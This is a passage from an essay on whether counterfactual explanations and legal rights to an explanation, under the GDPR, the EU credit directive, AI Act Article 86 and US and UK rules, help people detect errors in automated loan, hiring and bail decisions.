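Counterfactuals are most useful for revealing discrimination. Kenji, the rejected applicant who would have got the job if he had been white, has grounds for complaint without knowing which of the two outcomes was correct, because his race should not have made a difference. The proofs about errors near the applicant therefore do not rule out this use of counterfactuals.

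Other cases need more evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejections led to a lawsuit over personality tests. The relevant counterfactual is that he would have got an interview if he had not scored badly on the test. He would also have to show that his disorder caused the low score and that it was irrelevant to the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs that could support this, but another candidate given the same counterfactual might not.

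The candidate also has to receive the right counterfactual. Suppose a woman who is not white would still have been refused an interview if she were white, or if she were a man, but would have got one if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone would have to test every combination of features that the employer is not allowed to use. With *n* such features, each with one alternative value, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is three for two features, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

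A decision can also be wrong because a pattern that usually holds does not fit the individual. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. The pattern makes sense because vegan diets often contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation can help him challenge the prediction, but only if he understands how veganism, iron and fatigue are connected.

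Finally, the data or the calculation may be wrong. Aisha applies for a mortgage, and the bank refuses her because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She would spot the mistake if the counterfactual named a debt-to-income ratio that she already meets, but she would probably miss it if the counterfactual mentioned a larger deposit instead. Huang and Grote conclude that it is easier and more reliable for the bank to show her its records and ask whether they are correct.

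### When the decision-maker chooses what to show

The explanations discussed so far have been honest. But organisations can choose or shape what they show people, and admitting a mistake could damage their reputation or expose them to legal claims.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how much an explanation can change people's opinion of an untrustworthy model. They first asked 47 law students which facts should influence bail decisions. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often favoured earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a bail model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students favoured. Forty-one of the students saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

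| What participants saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9% |
| Explanation that mentioned race and gender | 10% |
| Explanation that left out race and gender | 70% |
| Explanation that left them out and mentioned jail terms and missed court dates | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is too large to be due to chance. Participants trusted the model when the explanation omitted what they would have objected to, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The participants were judging whether courts should use the model, so their role was closer to an overseer's than to a defendant's.

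A person who receives one explanation cannot check whether it is true. *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020) compares this person to a customer turned away from a nightclub. The bouncer can give any reason he likes, and the customer cannot see how he really decides. The same problem arises whenever people can reach a model only through a company's website or another remote service. Le Merrer and Trédan also found that checking several explanations for inconsistencies was unlikely to expose a false one in practice.

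People could try to pool their explanations, perhaps with help from a charity. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how much data such a group would need. They treat a local explanation as a simple rule that is supposed to match the model for people similar to the recipient. The group needs the decisions on several such people to check the rule, and there may be very few of them. If an explanation covers only people in the same half of the range as the applicant on each of 20 unrelated features, about one person in a million would qualify. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that reliably checking complex systems requires an independent auditor with much fuller access to the model.

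An earlier paper, *XAudit* (Yadav, 2022), was more optimistic and found counterfactual explanations "extremely helpful" for auditing. But it studied simple models, and its auditor could choose which cases to submit to the model, whereas the group in Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's paper had only random cases. This difference suggests that people would learn more from explanations if they could choose the cases themselves.

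### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal by the decision-maker's own standards. The most straightforward is wrong input data. If the applicant can prove that she earns £50,000, not the £30,000 the bank recorded, and the model would approve her with the correct figure, the bank should reverse its refusal. To keep refusing her, it would have to argue that its model is unreliable. A mistake that makes no difference to the outcome would not justify a reversal, so she needs to know what the bank has recorded and what the model would do with the correct information.

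A second kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. When a bank builds a model, some of its choices are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, if the data on the applicant are correct,

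chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve her) and (share that refuse her).

Suppose that 30 out of 100 equally good models would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse her. If she deserves approval, 70 models are wrong, and if she deserves refusal, 30 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

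This does not mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If she deserves a refusal, all 70 models that refuse her are right, including the one the bank used. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) similarly objects that disagreement shows only that a prediction could have been different, not that it was incorrect. Even if all 100 models refused her, they could all be wrong, for example because they learned from the same biased records.

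Disagreement between models may still be a reason to question a decision. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), an applicant may have grounds to doubt that a refusal was fair and objective if an equally accurate model would have approved her. The paper also cites research in which disagreement was greatest near the threshold and disproportionately affected people from minority groups. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) suggests measuring how often models disagree about each person. A bank could use this measure to send disputed cases to a human reviewer, which seems easier to justify than automatically reversing the decisions.

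It is not clear how many people this would affect. A study of reoffending predictions, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), concludes that models may disagree far less than worst-case calculations suggest, because many different models can still make mostly the same predictions. Producing the evidence would also take a lot of work, since a bank would have to train many models and make sure that each one met its standards for fairness and accountability.

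The third kind of evidence is a relevant fact that the system never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes, early drafts or a version history that shows how the essay developed. Yaojun's thalassaemia is another example. Such a fact can show that the original decision was wrong, even if it was reasonable given the recorded facts.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if decision-makers use the best possible predictions. But this holds in general only when the threshold is 50%. Suppose a bank requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 100 applicants each appear to have an 86% chance. It approves them all, and 14 default. New evidence then shows that half have a 96% chance and half a 76% chance. The bank now refuses the second group, including 38 people who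 would have repaid, and two people in the first group default. The number of wrong decisions rises from 14 to 40. The bank is still better off, because its 80% threshold implies that it considers a default four times as costly as refusing someone who would have repaid. More evidence therefore serves the decision-maker's aims without necessarily reducing the number of wrong refusals.

New facts are also hard to assess. The bank usually has no model that includes them, so the applicant has to explain why they matter and a person has to judge whether she is right. Applicants will mostly mention facts that help them, so the bank has a reason to be sceptical. Answering every submission could also be expensive.

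### Letting people test decisions

Freiesleben and colleagues, like Huang and Grote, want people to be able to submit changed inputs and see what the model would have decided. Huang and Grote argue that someone who chooses her own questions depends less on the counterfactuals an organisation prefers to show. She can also use what she knows about herself, as Behm could have done by asking about the personality test. Lakkaraju and Bastani's study provides a little evidence for this. When six other law students could explore different explanations of the bail model, only one student trusted the model.

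*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes making the idea a legal right. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system that made it. They could submit up to 50 changed applications and see the resulting scores, but not the model's internal workings. In Stewart's example, an employer's system rejects Maria, who is 58, because she scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71, and changing her name raises it to 0.58.

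Maria could use these results to appeal, and the employer would have to justify the differences. She would not automatically get the job, which seems right, because the tests do not show that she was the best candidate and the employer might have a legitimate explanation. For example, a later graduation year might suggest that she progressed faster, because she would have gained the same experience in a shorter career.

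To support the proposal, Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over automated decisions, 120 of which had ended. People who obtained evidence about how the system behaved, such as its inputs or patterns in its outputs, won or got a substantial settlement in 101 of 109 cases. Those without it succeeded in one of 11. The quality of the explanation seemed to make little difference. People with evidence succeeded at least 92% of the time whether the explanation was detailed, partial or absent, while the four people who had detailed explanations but no evidence all lost.

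These figures don't show that access to evidence caused the successes. Stewart notes that lawyers may turn down cases they cannot prove, and that people with strong cases may find it easier to obtain evidence. The classification adds to this problem, because Stewart counted borderline cases as having partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims, which is itself a sign of a strong case. One person classified all the cases, and the totals differ slightly between analyses. In six cases against online platforms, people had full access to evidence about the algorithms but still lost because US law protected the companies from liability.

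The most common objections to testing rights concern secrecy and manipulation. With enough queries, someone could reconstruct a company's model or infer private information about other people. Applicants might also learn how to raise their scores without becoming more suitable, and Huang and Grote warn that already privileged people would be best able to do this. Limiting queries reduces these risks but also makes real faults harder to find. Fifty queries would cover every combination of five forbidden features, but fewer than one in 20 of the combinations of ten.

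Organisations could also undermine the tests by making a system behave differently during them. Stewart proposes unannounced inspections and penalties to prevent this. Huang and Grote mention the objection that testing rights would hold automated systems to a higher standard than human decision-makers, who rarely have to say what they would have decided in 50 other cases. Stewart replies that people can question a human decision-maker in court but can question a model only by testing it.

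Stewart expects the costs to be manageable because few people would use the right. In the United States, about 200 million people have active credit records, and they file about 8 million disputes a year. Each dispute costs about $5 to $10 to handle, so the total is $40 million to $80 million a year. But investigating why a name changed a model's output may be much harder than correcting a credit record, so each case could cost more.

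Many people would also not know what to test. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with headaches who knows everything about her daily life but not which parts matter to a doctor. They suggest providing case workers who understand both the law and the model. Stewart proposes that the organisation run a standard set of 10 to 15 tests on request and report the results in plain language. The person would then have about 35 queries left to test their own suspicions, but Stewart accepts that most people may need professional help to use them well. In American housing, trained testers working for civil rights organisations usually do the testing for discrimination, rather than people trying to rent a home.

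## Do legal rights to an explanation help people detect errors?

Stewart's right to test a system is only a proposal. Existing laws instead require organisations to tell people something about how they reached a decision, but what they must disclose varies considerably. In the EU, a refused loan applicant can often find out which of her data the bank used and how, while in the United States the bank may send her a reason general enough to apply to thousands of other people.

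### A refused phone contract

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them (Article 15(1)(h)). An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent to automate such a decision must also let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome (Article 22(3)).

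Article 22(3) of the GDPR does not mention explanations. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, mentions a right to an explanation, but recitals do not have the same legal force as articles. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) sets out a narrow right that lawyers could derive by reading the articles together. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) concluded that the GDPR created no general right to an explanation. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) reported that no court had yet settled the matter.

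The Court of Justice of the European Union largely did so in February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's creditworthiness. The refusal was puzzling because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that she asked for the logic behind the assessment so that she could understand the calculation and, if necessary, correct it.

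An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by neither giving a woman meaningful information nor properly explaining why it could not. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling was unsure what the company had to hand over, so it asked the EU court.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarizes a judgment on what a company must explain to a customer whose credit it assessed automatically. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result, a counterfactual explanation, could be appropriate. The Court's reason was that the explanation must enable her to understand the decision and challenge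 it.

The word "actually" in the ruling means that an explanation needs some faithfulness as well as clarity. A language model can write a sensible reason for any refusal, but if that reason played no part in the assessment, it does not describe what the company did. A customer still cannot check whether the company has told the truth, which is Le Merrer and Trédan's bouncer problem.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a company cannot simply refuse on this ground and must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. EU countries also may not have a blanket rule that denies access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Someone independent of the company would therefore see the information, even if the customer might never see it.

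### Which errors could the applicant find?

Suppose a bank bound by this ruling has refused the loan applicant whose income it recorded as £30,000 instead of £50,000. She asks for an explanation, and the bank replies that it used her income, her time in her current job and her repayment record, and would have approved her if her income were £45,000. She already earns more than that, so she knows something is wrong even though the bank did not tell her what income it recorded.

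If the bank had instead told her that it would have approved a smaller loan, she would probably have missed the mistake. The Court suggested that counterfactuals could be useful but didn't say which one a company should choose, and a company has little reason to choose the one most likely to start a dispute.

A more reliable option is to request a copy of the personal data the bank holds about her, which Article 15 also entitles her to. The copy would show the figure of £30,000, and Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected. This is close to what Huang and Grote recommended. The explanation still helps, because a bank may hold hundreds of facts about a customer and she needs to know which ones mattered.

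But she has to ask, and the bank then has a month to reply, or up to three months if the request is complex. By then she may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or lost the house she wanted to buy.

These rights help much less if the bank recorded her income correctly but its model underrates self-employed people like her. The bank has to explain how it used her data, but the Court's formula does not obviously require it to disclose how often the model is wrong about the self-employed, or whom the bank approved instead. Freiesleben and colleagues also showed that an accurate explanation would seldom prove such an error on its own.

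The right to human intervention could help with either kind of mistake. She could send her payslips to the reviewer, who would then have evidence that the model never received. If she has nothing to send, the reviewer has only what an ordinary overseer has, which is a score and perhaps a chart of the reasons for it. In the job-applicant experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, such charts kept people's judgments closer to wrong scores.

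### The "solely automated" limit

Article 22 covers only decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Computers influence many more decisions than these. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, describes how European data protection authorities have tried to stop organisations from avoiding the rule by adding a person who approves everything. Their guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review".

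Article 22 would not cover a bank's decisions if a loan officer really considered each file. The officer might still follow most of the wrong scores, as participants did in several experiments. An applicant could then lose the right to an explanation because of a review that did not protect her.

The EU court reduced this problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. As a result, a credit agency may have to explain its score even when someone else refuses the loan. But the agency may not know how the lender used the score. A customer with a good score could get a full explanation of it and still not learn why the lender wanted a better one.

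### When a person makes the final decision

Two newer EU laws apply to decisions even when a person makes the final decision. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries have had to apply since 20 November 2026, covers most ordinary consumer loans. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever a lender's creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer actively takes part. Applicants can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and request a review of a refusal.

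A lender would not satisfy this rule by writing "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria", which explains none of the logic. "Your income was too low for this loan" is probably inadequate too. A lender might instead send every applicant the same general description of its scoring system. The directive refers to an explanation of the assessment, which suggests that the explanation must cover the applicant's own assessment, but the rule is too new for courts to have settled this. The directive's reference to "risks" is unusual and could help applicants argue that they should be told how often the system makes mistakes.

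The directive also addresses wrong records more directly. A lender that refuses someone after consulting a credit database must tell her the result of the search and which database it used. She then knows where to look for a debt that she has already paid or that belongs to somebody else.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, goes beyond credit. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include software for scoring credit, sorting CVs and marking exams. If an organisation uses such a system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers the decision harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the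 decision taken".

The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so a refused borrower will usually rely on the GDPR or the credit directive. Article 86 matters more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after a computer scored their CV, because the recruiter's involvement may mean that the GDPR's right to an explanation does not apply.

An employer could write to such an applicant: "An AI system scored your CV. A recruiter considered the score and decided that other candidates had more relevant experience." This explanation covers the system's role and arguably the main element of the decision. But it would fit almost any rejection, and if the system had marked her down for poor English when she is fluent, she would not learn that from it.

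Whether this letter is "meaningful" depends on how courts read the word. If they borrow the standard from the Dun & Bradstreet case, the letter would fail because it doesn't explain how the system used her data. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, also read Article 86 as a way to enable people to contest decisions. But they point out that legal explanations need not be fully personalised and may address an "average" customer. Such an explanation is unlikely to reveal a mistake in an individual customer's case.

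The employer may also know little about the software it bought. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that suppliers provide a card with each explanation, stating what the explanation means and what its limits are. The employer could use the card to write the explanation it owes the applicant. A stated limit, such as "this chart does not show whether the score was correct", might also make readers less likely to take the explanation as proof. However, the experiments on general warnings about AI give little reason to expect a large effect.

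### Did the 2026 delay move Article 86?

In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The amending regulation postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. It does not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the Act's general starting date as 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that it stayed the same. Going by the wording alone, the right to an explanation has applied since that date.

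The right may have little practical effect yet, however. Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying them (Section 1 of Chapter III). A company could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Annex III already lists the relevant uses, including CV-sorting software, so there is no need to wait for the classification rules.

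Article 111(2) creates a bigger obstacle. For high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin, the Act applies to operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private companies have no such deadline. The exemption refers to the whole regulation, not just the postponed chapter. Read literally, this means a private employer that installed a CV-scoring system in 2026 and never significantly changed its design might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

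### Britain, California and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of its version have allowed significant automated decisions more freely, with stricter limits where they involve sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about such decisions and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. People also keep the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

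California's privacy regulator finalised rules in 2025 that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. People will be able to ask how a business used automated technology to make a significant decision about them, including how the technology processed their information to produce its output. This right is closer to the EU approach than to federal credit rules.

Under those federal rules, US lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can request them. The rules forbid empty reasons but let lenders tick generic ones on a checklist. The reasons must still be true, and the appendix to the rules warns lenders not to tick the closest item on the list if they did not use that factor.

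A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, does more to expose errors. If a lender refuses an applicant because of a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report, disclose any credit score it used, and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute anything inaccurate. She therefore does not need to know about these rights beforehand. The copy would reveal a loan wrongly marked as unpaid, but not the mistyped income, because that error is in the bank's own file and American credit reports do not normally include income.

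The table applies the main duties to the case of the applicant whose bank mistyped her income. The GDPR entries follow the 2025 ruling. The other EU answers are interpretations of the legal text, and courts could reject them.

| Duty | Would an empty reason be enough? | Would a generic reason be enough? | Would she discover the wrong income? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | No | No | Yes, if she also requests a copy of her data |
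| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | No | Probably not | Perhaps, from the explanation or the review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Possibly | Only if the organisation chooses to mention it |
| US credit notices | No | Yes | Probably not |

None of these duties allows an entirely empty reason, but the laws differ in how they treat generic reasons, which are harder for an applicant to recognise as unhelpful. For example, someone who knows she is not rich may accept "Income insufficient" as an answer.

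### What people receive

A legal right to an explanation does not guarantee a useful one. The claimant in the Dun & Bradstreet case had already won a final ruling when the dispute over its meaning went to the EU court. An Austrian court applied the EU judgment on 28 May 2025 and gave the company four weeks to provide proper information. Few people would go that far over a €10 phone contract, so most will only ever see the company's first reply.

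Facebook's explanations of adverts show how a company can give true reasons that reveal little. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou and colleagues bought adverts aimed at volunteers and compared the targeting criteria they had used with the reasons Facebook displayed. Apart from basic facts such as age and location, an explanation mentioned at most one criterion, even when the advertiser had used several. Facebook tended to show the one that applied to the most users.

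Someone looking for a problem needs nearly the opposite. If an advertiser combined a common interest with a rare and sensitive one, the user would read only about the common one. The explanation would be accurate but generic by design. Facebook has changed its explanations since 2018, so the study shows what can happen but may not describe what users see now.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires an online platform to give users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when the platform removes a post or restricts an account. Platforms must also send copies, without personal data, to a public database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), examined more than 350 million entries that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found that many entries were inconsistent and that the platforms had only partly followed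 the database's intended structure.

At that rate, the platforms were producing about 3.5 million statements a day, far too many for people to write individually. The database does not include the posts, so researchers cannot use it to tell how many of the decisions were wrong. But it shows that a legal duty to give specific reasons can produce huge numbers of standard entries that even researchers struggle to interpret.

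### Is the right worth having?

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations for "informed self-advocacy", meaning that they can represent their own interests to the institutions that have power over them. Someone who knows the rules can plan around them and can hold a decision-maker responsible for breaking them. This defence of the right does not depend on how many errors explanations expose. For example, a refused loan applicant who learns that lenders want two years in the same job can plan for that, even if her refusal was correct.

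The argument is persuasive for good explanations but much weaker for generic ones. Telling a rejected applicant that "other candidates had more relevant experience" doesn't help her plan or give her anything to hold the employer to. It might even make her less able to defend her interests by convincing her that there is nothing to contest.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made the best-known case against relying on a right to an explanation in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives people a remedy that most lack the time, money or expertise to use. They saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, such as the duty to assess risks before using a system and certification schemes that could involve outside scrutiny.

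*Bridging the Transparency Gap* adds that a right to an explanation could do harm. Because useful explanations are hard to produce, a law might end up permitting poor automated decisions as long as people receive some explanation, even one they cannot use to challenge the outcome. Empty reasons posed a similar danger in the experiments, but here the explanation would satisfy the law as well as the reader. An employer that has sent a compliant letter may see less need to check whether its system works.

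The European Commission's *AI Act* page justifies the Act partly on the grounds that it is difficult to assess whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged when nobody can find out why a system made a decision. This is true, but knowing the reason may not be enough, especially if the organisation decides how much of it to share.

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues derived requirements from several areas of European law and found that existing explanation methods did not fully meet them. One major technical weakness was correctness, or how faithfully a method describes the model.

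Sovrano and colleagues graded ten methods from 1 to 5 on several properties relevant to the AI Act. LIME received only 2 for each of three aspects of faithfulness and 1 for stability. A common method for producing counterfactuals received 5 for naming only features that affected the output, but 1 for stability. An applicant might get different reasons from such an unstable method on different days, even though nothing about her case had changed.

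These grades are expert judgements, not measurements. ChatGPT proposed initial scores, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature. They describe the results as a guide to promising methods, not as proof that any method is lawful. They did not test whether people who receive these explanations notice wrong decisions, so an explanation that scores well for compliance could still fail to expose an error.

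*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that current methods for generating explanations are inadequate. It favours "justifiable AI" and wants courts to read the word "explanation" broadly. This is appealing because an accurate account of how a model reached a refusal does not show whether the refusal was right. But an organisation that must justify its decisions will also try to make them sound good, and language models are very capable of helping with that. Under a duty to justify, someone with access to the evidence would need to test the justification.

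Article 77 of the EU's AI Act gives some public bodies part of that access. Authorities that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation that companies keep under the Act, if they need it for their work. An equality body could compare thousands of decisions and discover that a hiring system underrates older women, which no single applicant could learn from her own letter. For now, equality bodies will find little documentation, because most duties to create it do not begin until December 2027.

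Edwards and Veale are right that most people will not use a right to an explanation, but a few determined people can improve that right for everyone else. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, a woman wanted to know why she could not have a cheap phone contract. Because she persisted, companies across the EU now have to explain what they actually did with a person's data, and can no longer keep the answer from a court by calling it a trade secret.
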